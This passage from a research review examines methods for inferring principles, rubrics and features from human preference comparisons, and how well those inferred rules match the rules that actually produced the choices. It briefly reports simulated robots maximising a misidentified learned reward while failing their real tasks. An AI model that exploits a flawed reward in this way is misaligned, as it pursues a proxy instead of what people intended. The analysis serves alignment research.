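| PRISM, group A, 30 pairs | No | 58% | 77% |
| PRISM, group B, 80 pairs | No | 57% | 61% |

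AlpacaEval contains 648 pairs of answers, each judged by four people. Findeis and colleagues took the majority choice and broke ties at random. GPT-4o agreed with people more often when it judged which answer was better without a constitution than when it followed the principles. The 68% agreement is therefore weak evidence for the principles, because the model could have reached it through its existing preferences. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that preferences a model already shares are hard to test.

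Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed every choice, so that the "preferred" answer was the one people had rejected. The constitution raised GPT-4o's agreement with these reversed choices from 27% to 66%, but their baseline shows that simply reversing each of GPT-4o's usual answers would give 72%. The constitution may have amounted to little more than an instruction to prefer bad answers. The researchers suspect that a few such principles can induce an "opposite persona" that chooses the worse answer even where no principle applies. The result shows that a constitution learned from 65 choices can redirect a model's judgment on new pairs, but any of several sets of "prefer the worse answer" principles might have done the same.

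The testing step contributed to the results. When the researchers replaced steps 4 and 5 with a random selection of candidates, agreement on the flipped data fell from 66% to 41%. The constitutions also worked with other models to some extent. With the constitution that did best on the training pairs, GPT-4o reached 70% agreement, Claude 3 Opus 59% (24% without it) and Claude 3 Haiku 60% (37% without it). GPT-3.5-Turbo reached only 39% on the small flipped test with constitutions that GPT-4o had written.

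Findeis and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model with 400 million parameters on the larger flipped set. With so little data, it did worse than a constitution, agreeing with the test labels only 50% of the time. They expect that a reward model trained on far more data could do better than a constitution.

The results for individual users are much weaker evidence. Findeis and colleagues chose two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, because the two users' preferences seemed to differ. Each user's own constitution predicted their choices better than the other user's did. But user A made only 12 choices, so the rise from 83% to 93% amounts to about one more correct prediction. For user B, the gain is half a prediction, averaged over the runs. The method also generated each user's three principles from the same choices used to test them, and three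 sentences can fit a dozen choices quite well by chance.

PRISM records conversations between people from many countries and 21 language models. Its creators had noticed that people born in one region ranked Mistral-7b unusually high. To find out why, Findeis and colleagues took 30 pairs in which members of this group had preferred Mistral-7b to another model. The constitutions suggested that they liked its concise answers. However, all 30 chosen answers came from Mistral-7b, so any principle that describes its style will fit. Testing whether conciseness matters to this group in particular would also require pairs in which its members rejected Mistral-7b, and other people's choices between similar answers.

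In a larger test, Findeis and colleagues extracted one constitution from 100 comparisons in which annotators had chosen the more helpful answer, and another from 100 in which they had chosen the less harmful one. On 1,000 unseen pairs of each kind, GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, agreed with people more often when given the matching constitution than when given none. Neither constitution worked well on the other kind of data, as one would expect if a fully harmless assistant sometimes has to refuse to help.

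### Principles as signs of bias

A constitution can also help find patterns that developers would not want a model to learn. Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini generate and test 400 principles on 1,000 comparisons. They picked out the worrying ones by hand and tested them on over 13,000 comparisons. The table gives the accuracy of four principles on the pairs where they apply, with the share of such pairs in brackets.

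| "Select the response that…" | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52% (80%) | 57% (97%) | 58% (97%) |
| contains redundant information | 45% (7%) | 40% (13%) | 35% (3%) |
| provides a numbered list format | 73% (12%) | 62% (46%) | 72% (18%) |
| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 50% (2%) | 41% (10%) | 58% (46%) |

Overly long answers probably don't appear in 97% of pairs, so GPT-4o-mini probably picked whichever answer was longer. Annotators chose that answer somewhat more than half the time. Yet when one answer contained redundant information, they usually chose the other, as in 65% of about 225 such pairs in PRISM. If redundant answers also tend to be long, these annotators probably liked something that often comes with length, such as detail, rather than length itself. The rule "Prefer longer answers" would then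 summarize the data fairly but misstate the reason for the choices.

Findeis and colleagues draw the same distinction. Their principles correlate with people's choices, but that does not show that anyone used them. They also warn that quite different constitutions may perform equally well, which is the Rashomon effect. Three of their six constitutions from AlpacaEval's original labels included principles favouring verbose or redundant answers, while one included a principle favouring concise ones. Each run used a different random sample of comparisons, so some of the variation between runs may come from the data. They did not search for other constitutions that fit a given sample equally well.

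Findeis and colleagues argue that a harmful principle deserves attention even if no annotator followed it, because a reward model trained on the same choices may learn it too. Even if a constitution contains no harmful principle, the data may still contain a bias that the method missed, especially one that affects few pairs. They also worry that someone could choose whichever explanation of a demographic group's choices supports a prejudice, and their software displays a warning with every constitution.

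### Features found before anyone looks at the choices

If we ask a language model why Maya chose an answer, it may make up a plausible reason. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead look first at how the answers differ. They convert both answers in each pair into embeddings and subtract one from the other. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild this difference from 32 features, of which only about four are active for any one pair.

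A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 further pairs, and the researchers discard it if the results don't correlate significantly with the feature. Only then do they use people's choices. For each feature, they fit

P(first answer chosen) = σ(α + β*z* + γℓ),

where σ is the logistic function, *z* is the strength of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are numbers estimated from the data. A positive β means that people tend to choose answers with the feature when length is held constant.

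This order lets researchers separate what a dataset can measure from what its annotators prefer. If both answers in every pair reflect secular values, even a large number of choices cannot show whether people prefer secular answers. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's answers, which came from many models, differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In another dataset, Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers to each prompt and was instructed to express diverse values. Those answers differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget travel. Annotators for both datasets received the same instructions, but their choices can reveal different preferences.

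On average across five datasets, the features improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a fine-tuned reward model did. Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on a slightly different set of five datasets, taking ten features or principles from each method per dataset. With length held constant, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. When they put both lists into one regression, 34 features and 21 principles were significant, so each list captured something that the other missed. The features were often more specific. For example, they showed that users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content.

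A correct correlation can easily mislead. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they concluded that the annotators were probably rejecting remarks about sustainability because these had nothing to do with the question. Indifference to the environment seems less likely, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The rules "avoid sustainability" and "stay on topic" fit these choices about equally well, but they would lead to very different answers to a question about solar panels.

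Movva and colleagues tested some rival explanations directly. They held length constant, and without that control, features related to length appeared among the preferences. They also checked whether LMArena users disliked answers that avoid sexual content only because those answers were refusals. The dislike remained after they controlled for refusals and after they removed every pair that contained one.

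The researchers also tested stability on one dataset by changing the random seed and then the embedding model, and found closely matching features each time. The features are therefore less likely to be accidents of a particular run. But a feature that appears in every run may still only correlate with what people care about, and the researchers note that they cannot be sure any feature influenced the choices.

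Some Community Alignment annotators also wrote down why they chose an answer. A language model judged that 60% of 5,000 such explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random. This supports the features more strongly than a match with the choices alone, although people often describe their own reasons inaccurately.

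The features do causally affect models trained on the data. Movva and colleagues reversed the choices in up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which people had most clearly voted against a refusal. A reward model trained on the original data scored 9% on a safety test, while one trained on the edited data scored 46%, with little change in its other scores. Developers can therefore use a feature to correct a model's behaviour without knowing why people voted as they did.

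*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a related approach in which GPT-4o names features based on the texts that activate them. The researchers sort the features by whether they correlate positively or negatively with human preferences. One positive feature covers calculations and programming, and another covers ethical considerations such as privacy. This sorting also relies on correlation, so it leaves the same doubt about whether these features are the reasons for people's preferences.

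### Debates, stated reasons and rubrics

A single explanation of Maya's choice may miss the consideration that mattered. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model play several personas who debate why someone preferred an answer, then derives principles from their competing rationales. The candidate principles should be more varied, but they are still limited to what the personas suggest. Either a language model or a decision tree then applies the principles. The tree has the advantage of making explicit how they are combined.

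Kingslin and colleagues tested this method on choices between pieces of creative work, where people often weigh several criteria at once. It predicted choices better on average than earlier methods based on principles, and language models preferred its constitutions. Neither result shows how many other constitutions would predict the choices equally well, and the models may have preferred these simply because their principles sounded thorough.

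People can also supply the candidate principles. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) extends the inverse method by using the reasons people give for their preferences. Survey participants overwhelmingly preferred the resulting constitution to one from the original method. When the researchers trained a model on each constitution, the benchmark scores hardly differed, but the model trained on the new constitution put much more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination.

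Other methods write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for scoring an answer, often for a single prompt. Its criteria can be more specific than a constitution's, such as "warns against using hot water" for Maya's question. A language model typically compares the chosen answer with the rejected one and writes criteria that distinguish them. *OpenRubrics* (2025) then keeps only rubrics consistent with the recorded choice. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which extends this approach to images, generates five candidate rubrics for each pair and runs a similar check.

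This check removes rubrics that contradict a choice but keeps competing rubrics that support it. "Is longer", "is more detailed" and "gives numbered steps" all favour the answer Maya chose, so all three pass. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) narrows the pool further by selecting a small core set that covers as much of its variety as possible. This removes repetition, which *CDRRM* (2026) identifies as a common fault of earlier rubrics, but the remaining criteria may still not be the reasons for anyone's choice.

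*C2* (2026) comes closer to dealing with rivals, because its method deliberately generates misleading rubrics as well as helpful ones. The researchers obtained at least one of each for 4,903 of 5,000 comparisons with one language model, and for 4,648 with another. So a model can write misleading criteria for almost any choice. In one test, rubrics that a reward model wrote for itself made its judgments worse.

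Rubrics can also change during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds new criteria by comparing answers as a model learns, since a fixed list may miss faults that appear only later. The added criteria improved scores by up to eight percentage points over human-written rubrics alone. Such gains are a good reason to use the new criteria in training, even if human judges would not have named them.

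### Reading a score when the true rule is unknown

If a constitution reproduces 68% of unseen choices, whether that is a good result depends on how predictable the choices are. People disagree and make mistakes, so perfect agreement is impossible. Movva and colleagues use their fine-tuned reward model to estimate the achievable accuracy. If the reward model predicts choices much better than a list of principles does, the list has left something out. If the two predict equally well, the principles may still be the wrong ones, since the reward model also only predicts choices.

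The scores of individual principles are harder to interpret. Ann gives accuracy, brevity and politeness weights of 4, 2 and 1. Suppose every combination of votes is equally common, and we test each criterion separately on the pairs to which it applies, as in step 4 above. Accuracy agrees with her choice 100% of the time, brevity 67% and politeness 56%. Brevity and politeness score lower because heavier criteria often outweigh them.

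Now suppose that equally accurate answers have the same number of headings, and that when two answers differ in accuracy, the more accurate one has more headings 80% of the time. The principle "Select the response with more headings" then scores 80%, which is higher than two of the three criteria Ann uses, even though she never considers headings.

A regression that included accuracy would expose the mistake, but the analyst would first have to measure accuracy, which can be difficult. Movva and colleagues filtered their data to remove questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct.

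More detailed judgments would help. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if we know which criteria each answer meets, we can work out which answer scores higher under a weighted rubric, but we cannot work out which criteria each answer meets from the preference alone. With three criteria that an answer either meets or fails, a pair of answers can have 64 combinations of results. The first answer wins under Ann's weights in 28 of them, so we cannot tell from her choice which of the 28 occurred. Annotators could record the results directly, but this would take six judgments per pair instead of one.

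## Experiments in which the true rule is known

Nobody can check whether a principle extracted from Maya's choice about the wine stain is the right one, because even she might be wrong about why she chose the longer answer. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing a rule themselves and using it to pick the winner of each pair. They give the method only the pairs and the winners, then compare the rule it finds with the one they chose, called the *planted rule*.

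When the true rule is known, an experiment can measure how many of the choices the recovered rule reproduces and how closely it matches the true rule. A method can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Suppose the true rule is "prefer stories about cats to stories about dogs", and all the cat stories take place indoors and all the dog stories outdoors. "Prefer indoor stories" then reproduces every choice, even though it is the wrong rule.

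### Three planted principles at a time

Findeis and colleagues tested Inverse Constitutional AI on three datasets, each with three planted principles and ten pairs per principle. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, extracted the principles and judged the pairs. The table shows how many choices it reproduced, averaged over six runs.

| Dataset | Planted principles | Without a constitution | With one | Range with one |
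|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | Cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon over raspberry ice cream | 38% | 87% | 73–97% |
| Aligned | Truthful over false, helpful over useless, polite over rude | 100% | 92% | 83–100% |
| Unaligned | The reverse of the aligned principles | 0% | 84% | 73–100% |

The researchers extracted each constitution from the same 30 pairs they tested it on, so these scores don't show whether the principles would work on new pairs. A small reward model fine-tuned on the same pairs scored 100% on all three datasets, though it produces no written principles.

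Findeis and colleagues read the constitutions to judge whether the method had found the planted principles, and concluded that the two often corresponded closely. They printed the best, median and worst constitution for each dataset. The best one for the orthogonal data correctly favours cats and lemon, but it also favours blue, whereas the paper describes the planted principle as green over blue. If green were the right answer, a judge who followed this constitution would get all ten colour pairs wrong and score at most 67%, but the best run scored 97%. The data therefore probably favoured blue, the reverse of the paper's description.

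The worst constitution for the same data includes "suggests a tangy treat for refreshment" and "focuses on stability and confidence in clothing choice". These principles seem to describe the reasons GPT-3.5-Turbo gave for choosing lemon ice cream or a particular shirt, rather than the flavour or the colour. They still helped reproduce 73% of the choices.

The other two datasets can't show whether a method has found three principles or one. When asked only for the best answer, GPT-3.5-Turbo made the same choice as the dataset in all 30 aligned pairs, so "choose the better answer" fits them as well as the three planted principles do. Likewise, "choose the worse answer" fits all 30 unaligned choices.

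On the orthogonal data, constitutions with more principles also reproduced more of the choices: 52% with one principle, 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. Three would have been enough if each had matched a different planted principle, and one run with three scored 100%. But two of the method's top three may concern the same planted principle.

### Scoring the match

Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, also tried to measure how well the lists matched. They took 150 rejected answers from Anthropic's harmlessness data and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to follow one of five principles from the original work on constitutional AI. The rewritten answer counted as the chosen one. They extracted principles from 100 pairs and tested them on the other 50.

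They also changed the method, because it sometimes generated principles that were far too narrow, such as one about a hot sauce called Sahawiq. In the first revised version, they ask for more general principles and keep the most typical one in each group instead of a random one. The second also finds pairs whose answers differ in similar ways and generates principles for three such pairs at a time.

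To score the match, a language model paired each recovered principle with a planted one and rated their similarity from 1 to 10.

| Constitution | Unseen choices reproduced | Similarity to the planted list |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 92% | 5.0 |
| First new version | 94% | 5.0 |
| Second new version | 93% | 5.4 |
| Unrelated principles, such as cats over dogs | 62.5% | 2.2 |
| The planted list itself | Not reported | 5.8 |

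The planted list scored only 5.8 when the model compared it with itself, which made Henneking and Beger doubt the model's ability to match and rate principles. The measure separates related lists from unrelated ones, but it is too crude to show that a list scoring 5.4 is better than one scoring 5.0. The differences in the other column are also small, since each test pair accounts for two percentage points.

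The unrelated principles should have reproduced about half the choices, but they reproduced more. Henneking and Beger suspect this happened because the judge tended not to choose harmful answers, whatever its instructions. If so, the single rule "choose the less harmful answer" might reproduce most of the choices, and a high score would not show that a method had found five separate principles.

The "semi-synthetic" test used real answers from UltraFeedback, which are rated from 1 to 5, and kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points. The original method reproduced 71% of the unseen choices, while the new versions reproduced 74% and 76%. On ordinary harmlessness data, without this filter, all three reproduced about 61%, while the unrelated principles reproduced 57%. Neither test has a planted rule, so they measure only how well a constitution reproduces choices. The results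 suggest that scores above 90% depend on unusually clear pairs.

### Conflict and overlap

Recovery is easier in these tests than it would be with real annotators. The planted principles are few and easy to put into words, and the labels contain little noise. A language model also wrote the answers specifically to differ on one of the principles.

The most important omission is pairs in which the principles conflict. Each pair in the orthogonal dataset tests a single planted principle, like the comparisons (+,0,0), (0,+,0) and (0,0,+), which eliminated none of Ann's 12 possible rules. Someone who cares most about cats and someone who cares most about lemon ice cream would make the same 30 choices. So a method could recover all three principles perfectly and still lack the combining rule that Clifford and colleagues ask for. Experimenters could test whether a method recovers that rule by planting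 a priority order and adding pairs such as a story about a cat eating raspberry ice cream and one about a dog eating lemon.

Planted principles can also overlap too much. For his master's thesis, also called *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), Timothy Kostolansky had a language model relabel 10,000 pairs from Anthropic's data, choosing the less harmful answer in half of them and the more helpful answer in the other half. He then grouped the pairs using embeddings, hoping that each group would contain pairs labelled by the same principle. Nearly every group was split about evenly between the two principles, because the grouping mostly followed conversation topics.

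Better sorting would have solved only part of the problem. Kostolansky points out that the less harmful answer was often also more helpful, so either principle could have produced the label. In other pairs the assigned principle didn't really apply, but the language model had to choose an answer anyway.

### Two criteria that agree on 95 of 100 pairs

Suppose Nora compares 100 pairs of answers and always chooses the more accurate one. The more accurate answer is longer in 95 pairs and shorter in the other five. The rule "choose the more accurate answer" matches all 100 choices and "choose the longer answer" matches 95, so only her choices in the other five pairs can distinguish the two rules.

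Five pairs are enough to tell the rules apart if Nora never makes a mistake. If she picks the less accurate answer 30% of the time, at random, the accuracy rule matches 70 of her choices on average and the length rule matches 68. About one time in six, she makes at least three mistakes in the five decisive pairs, and the length rule fits better. Testing the rules on new pairs doesn't help much if accuracy and length are just as closely related there.

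With this many mistakes, it would take about 25 conflicting pairs for Nora's usual 70% to be two standard errors from an even split. Collecting that many in the old proportions would take about 500 comparisons. An analyst who can measure both criteria could instead select 25 conflicting pairs and show her only those.

In general, learning what each feature of an answer contributes requires some chance of seeing every combination of features (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*). If two features always occur together, no amount of data can separate their effects, and if they usually do, reliable estimates may require a lot of data.

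They also describe a correlation that comes from who asks the questions. Medical experts tend to ask about specialised topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them. An analyst who doesn't know who the experts are may conclude that people in general like jargon. The planted-rule tests above avoid this problem because the same rule labels every pair, whoever wrote the question.

### Good predictions and bad behaviour

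Confusing accuracy with length does little harm while the two go together. It can do much more harm if a developer trains a system to maximise the inferred reward, because the system may find ways to increase length without increasing accuracy. Tien, He and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure with simulated robots and known reward functions in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022).

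An expert robot trained on the true reward acted at random between 0% and 100% of the time, producing 324 trajectories of varying quality. In each of the 52,326 possible pairs, the true reward determined which trajectory was preferred. A neural network learned a reward function from these comparisons, and a new robot learned to maximise it.

| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
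|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch a patient's itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used. The network also received irrelevant information, including the angles and speeds of the arm's joints. Speed was weakly correlated with reward in the training data, so the learned reward included a small bonus for it. A robot trained to maximise the learned reward folded its arm and spun much faster than any robot in the data. It successfully maximised that reward, scoring 45 to the expert's 3, but its true reward was −43, compared with the expert's −6.

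Removing the irrelevant features greatly improved the robot's performance on this task. It also slightly improved predictions on unseen comparisons, so the data contained some evidence against those features. But in general, prediction accuracy was a poor guide to behaviour. Some reward functions with 99.5% prediction accuracy led to worse behaviour than others that were trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy.

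The feeding robot failed because of a relevant feature, so removing irrelevant features could not correct the mistake. Robots in the training data nearly always approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving the spoon towards the back of the patient's head usually brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward kept increasing after the spoon had passed the mouth, and the new robot kept moving it in that direction.

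Scratching was harder still. The robot had to touch the right place, move a certain distance and not press too hard. The network received all the necessary measurements but failed to learn the task, even without irrelevant features. Its performance rose sharply once the researchers added a feature that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched. The tests of Inverse Constitutional AI provide the same advantage by planting principles that a language model can easily name.

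Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 6% to 60%, but success at reaching rose only from 4% to 10%, and at scratching from 0% to 1%. In a running task, 7,140 comparisons were enough to learn a roughly correct reward. The true reward in that task depended almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly as an input.

Tien and colleagues also simulated judges who make mistakes. Errors in under 3% of the labels could make the robot's behaviour much worse without lowering prediction accuracy. Hiding a relevant feature did even more damage. In one feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the network's input included the food's location, and 4% when it did not.

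### Newer tests and a possible remedy

Language models can make the same mistake. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a test with lists of five foods, four from one category and one from another. The true rule is to choose the odd one out, but when the four are always fruits, "choose the item that isn't a fruit" gives the same answers. Reward models trained on one category often did no better than chance (20%) on the others. A method that also trained on unlabelled examples from the new category learned the true rule.

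Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, argue that a model can keep relying on an irrelevant feature even with unlimited data of the same kind. This can happen even though Nora's conflicting pairs are evidence against the length rule. Suppose she makes no mistakes, but a program that learns from her choices can judge accuracy correctly only 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to length. Its judgment of accuracy then conflicts with length in 23 of every 100 pairs, and the longer answer is the more accurate one in 19 of those. However many pairs the program sees, it predicts Nora's choices best by following length when the two conflict.

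Their remedy is to add *ties*, pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in the irrelevant feature. For example, a developer might pair an answer with a padded version of itself and let each win half the time. A model that gives the longer version a higher score then learns to reduce the difference. The strength of this correction is proportional to tanh(*m*/2), where *m* is the difference in scores, so a tie with a difference of 2 has almost eight times the effect of one with a difference of 0.2, and a tie with no difference has no effect.

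Moya and colleagues therefore select the ties with the largest differences, or estimate how much each tie would help, which takes more computation. In experiments ranging from simple models to large language models, both approaches reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as randomly chosen ties did, but needed fewer ties.

The developer has to know in advance that length is irrelevant. If people like longer answers, these ties will train a real preference out of the model. The developer could check this by asking people to choose between the original answers and the padded ones.

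## Experiments that keep the data and change the model or the combining rule

Researchers can check how much of an inferred rule comes from the method, even when nobody knows which rule produced the choices. They keep the choices and change one part of the method, such as the language model or the combining rule. If the inferred rule changes, the choices alone did not determine it. Clifford and colleagues ran this kind of test on written principles in 2026.

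### Proposing, applying and combining

They divide the work of Inverse Constitutional AI into three roles:

- The *discoverer* is a language model that reads pairs of answers and proposes principles.
- The *annotator* is a language model that applies each principle to each pair. It votes for one answer or reports that the principle doesn't apply.
- The *executor* makes the final choice. It is the combining rule.

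Suppose five principles apply to a pair of answers. The highest-ranked principle and one other favour answer A, and the remaining three favour answer B. A priority order picks A, while a majority vote picks B. If the executor is a language model, it reads the whole constitution and both answers, then picks one. It might pick either, and nobody can see how it weighed the principles.

The researchers used choices from three datasets, with 128 test pairs from AlpacaEval and 400 each from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They ran the method with six models that were small or no longer new: DeepSeek v3.1 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. They built each 30-principle constitution one principle at a time, always adding the one that most improved a majority vote on the training pairs.

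### The same principles under different combining rules

The table gives averages over the 18 combinations of model and dataset. "Refined" refers to an improved way of writing principles, described below.

| Executor | Accuracy on test pairs, original | Accuracy, refined | Agreement with the LLM judge, original | Agreement, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
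| Priority order | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |
| Ensemble of trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |

With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote differ in accuracy by only 3.8 percentage points, but they make different choices in 26.6% of pairs. When they disagree, exactly one of them matches the person's choice. So the judge must have been right and the majority vote wrong in about 15% of pairs, and the reverse in about 11%.

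Clifford and colleagues suspect that the judge does more than apply the constitution. It can decide which principles matter, add criteria that the constitution lacks, and settle conflicts by its own preferences. If so, some of the accuracy comes from the judge rather than the constitution. Their results tables don't include a judge without a constitution, which would help show how much. In earlier tests by Findeis and colleagues, GPT-4o matched people's choices on AlpacaEval more often without a constitution than with one.

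*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ran a more direct test by reversing the criterion while keeping the medical conversations and responses the same. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time, but the judge tested did so for only 16.8% of the responses written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by LLaMA. A few faulty reversals may have lowered these figures, because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers' manual check was only qualitative. Even so, the figures are low enough to suggest that the judge often relied on its own idea of a good response.

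The way Clifford and colleagues selected principles may have widened the gap between the judge and the majority vote. They chose the list to suit a majority vote on the training pairs, so the majority vote scored 69.5% on those pairs but only 60.7% on new ones. The judge's score fell less, from 66.4% to 64.5%. When they instead ranked each principle separately, as the original method does, the majority vote scored 62.7% on new pairs and the judge 64.1%.

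The other detail is the wording of the prompts. The judge's prompt includes the user's question. The annotator's prompt has no separate place for it, so unless the researchers included the question with the two answers, the judge had information that the votes did not reflect. The annotator also has instructions to judge decisively and, in doubtful cases, to pick whichever answer fits better overall. A principle that barely distinguishes the answers therefore still contributes a full vote.

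### Why small trees look like priority orders

A decision tree checks one principle's vote at a time, and the result determines which vote it checks next. Each path ends in a *leaf*, which gives the choice. In theory, a tree can represent any way of combining votes, including a majority vote. But in this experiment the trees did slightly worse than the majority vote, and Clifford and colleagues prove a lemma that helps explain why.

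Suppose an odd number *d* of principles all vote for A or B. A tree that reproduces the majority vote exactly needs at least

2^((*d* − 1)/2)

leaves. To see why, take a leaf that picks A. The path to it must include at least (*d* + 1)/2 votes for A, because otherwise the votes not yet seen could give B the majority. That leaves at most (*d* − 1)/2 votes free, so the leaf covers at most 2^((*d* − 1)/2) patterns of votes. A wins in half of all patterns, which is 2^(*d* − 1). Dividing the second number by the first gives the minimum number of leaves that pick A.

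For three principles the formula gives two leaves, although a working tree needs six. For 29 principles it gives 16,384. Each dataset had at most 800 training pairs, so a tree fitted to one would have had far too few leaves even with one leaf per pair.

A decision tree needs very few leaves to represent a priority order. It checks the top principle's vote, stops if that vote is for A or B, and moves to the next principle if the top one doesn't apply. With *d* principles, this takes 2*d* + 1 leaves, or 61 when *d* is 30. Analysts usually limit a tree's size to keep it readable and to stop it from fitting noise, and this limit favours rules that need few leaves. With the refined principles, the fitted trees made the same choice as the priority order in 95.5% of test pairs, but matched the majority vote in only 83.7%.

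So an analyst who fits a small tree and gets something like a priority order has learned little about whether people rank their criteria. Kingslin and colleagues also used a decision tree to apply their principles, and would face the same problem if their tree was small. An ensemble, which adds up the results of many trees, can imitate counting more easily than a single tree can. Here it did about as well as the majority vote, but not reliably better.

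### The same principle applied by different models

The votes also depend on the model. Clifford and colleagues took ten original principles from each discoverer and had all six models apply all 60. On average, two models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When they agreed that it did, they voted for the same answer 72.2% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses.

A single model also changed its vote 19.5% of the time when asked again about the same principles, even though the researchers had set the models' randomness to its minimum. Two models differ on 27.8% of votes, and about 19.5 percentage points of that is what you'd expect from this inconsistency alone. The other 8.3 points reflect lasting differences in how the models interpret the principles.

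Much of that remainder comes from GPT-5.4-nano, which Clifford and colleagues describe as the weakest model. Pairs that include it agree on about 66% of votes, while the other pairs average 75%. DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and GPT-4o agree on 79.9%, close to the rate at which a model agrees with itself. These averages have wide margins of error, but they suggest that capable models interpret most principles similarly.

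Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, turn this split into a measure of how ambiguous a rule is. Let *x* be the probability that a rater says a rule permits a given case, *x̄* its average over all raters, and *s*² its variance between them. The rule's ambiguity in that case is

4*x̄*(1 − *x̄*) = 4 × average of *x*(1 − *x*) + 4*s*².

The first term on the right measures each rater's own uncertainty, and the second measures disagreement between raters. For example, raters might judge whether the rule "students cannot use AI for their homework" permits a student to use AI to quiz herself. If every rater is torn, *x* is 0.5 for all of them and the ambiguity is 1, all from the first term. If half the raters are sure the rule permits this and half are sure it doesn't, the ambiguity is also 1, but all from the second term. Clearer wording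 may help raters who are torn, but when raters are sure and disagree, someone has to decide which reading is intended.

Models disagree much more about some rules than others. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 rules from the constitution of Anthropic's model Claude and asked five open models whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85%.

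Unanimity among five models is a stricter test than agreement between two, which makes these figures look worse than those of Clifford and colleagues. If one model dissents, six of the ten pairs still agree. A rule with a single dissenter in half of the conversations and unanimity in the rest would therefore have an average pairwise agreement of 80%.

He and colleagues also found a partial remedy for disagreement between models. The models mostly read rules broadly by default, but how broadly depended on the model and the rule. For the five most disputed rules, the researchers tested twelve instructions on how to read them, based on the ways courts interpret statutes, and gave every model the same instruction each time. Agreement usually improved, although for some rules only a few of the instructions helped.

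Stronger judges disagree too. *ComplexIF* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B check the same saved responses against the same criteria. Averaged over the 14 models that wrote the responses, the most lenient judge passed 68.1% and the strictest 61.2%. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the 1.8-point change in score from replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its successor. A difference in leniency doesn't necessarily affect pairwise comparisons, though, because a lenient judge may be equally lenient towards both answers.

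Judges' scores also depend on how researchers put the question. In *RubricEval* (2026), three judges checked one model's responses against whole lists of criteria without reasoning first, and their scores ranged from 55% to 80%. When they considered one criterion at a time and reasoned about it, the range narrowed to 62–74%. Clifford and colleagues used a procedure closer to the less reliable format, since their annotators received several principles at once and their judges had to reply with a single letter. Some of the disagreement they measured might therefore disappear with a better procedure.

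### Refining the principles

Clifford and colleagues tried to reduce the disagreement by improving the principles. The original method kept 100 of its 400 candidates, many of them very narrow. In DeepSeek's constitution for AlpacaEval, the median principle applied to only 0.4% of the training pairs, or about two out of 520. A principle that applies to two pairs can easily be right about both by luck.

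The new procedure, called ICAI+, tests each principle while the list is still growing:

1. The discoverer proposes a principle, and the annotator applies it to between 20 and 100 training pairs.
2. The program drops the principle if it applies to too few pairs (fewer than 2–4%) or is right less than 55–60% of the time.
3. If the principle is only moderately accurate, below about 65–70%, a language model sees some pairs it got wrong and some it got right. The model then rewrites the principle, adding conditions or exceptions to correct the mistakes.
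4. The program tests the new version, and continues until it has 50 principles.

An original principle might favour an answer that "includes more specific hashtags". A refined one favours concrete details about features, except when the user asks for brevity or a simple format. Across the 18 combinations, the average selected principle applied to 14% of training pairs under the original method and 51% under the new one. With 30 principles, the majority is therefore taken over about fifteen votes per pair instead of about four.

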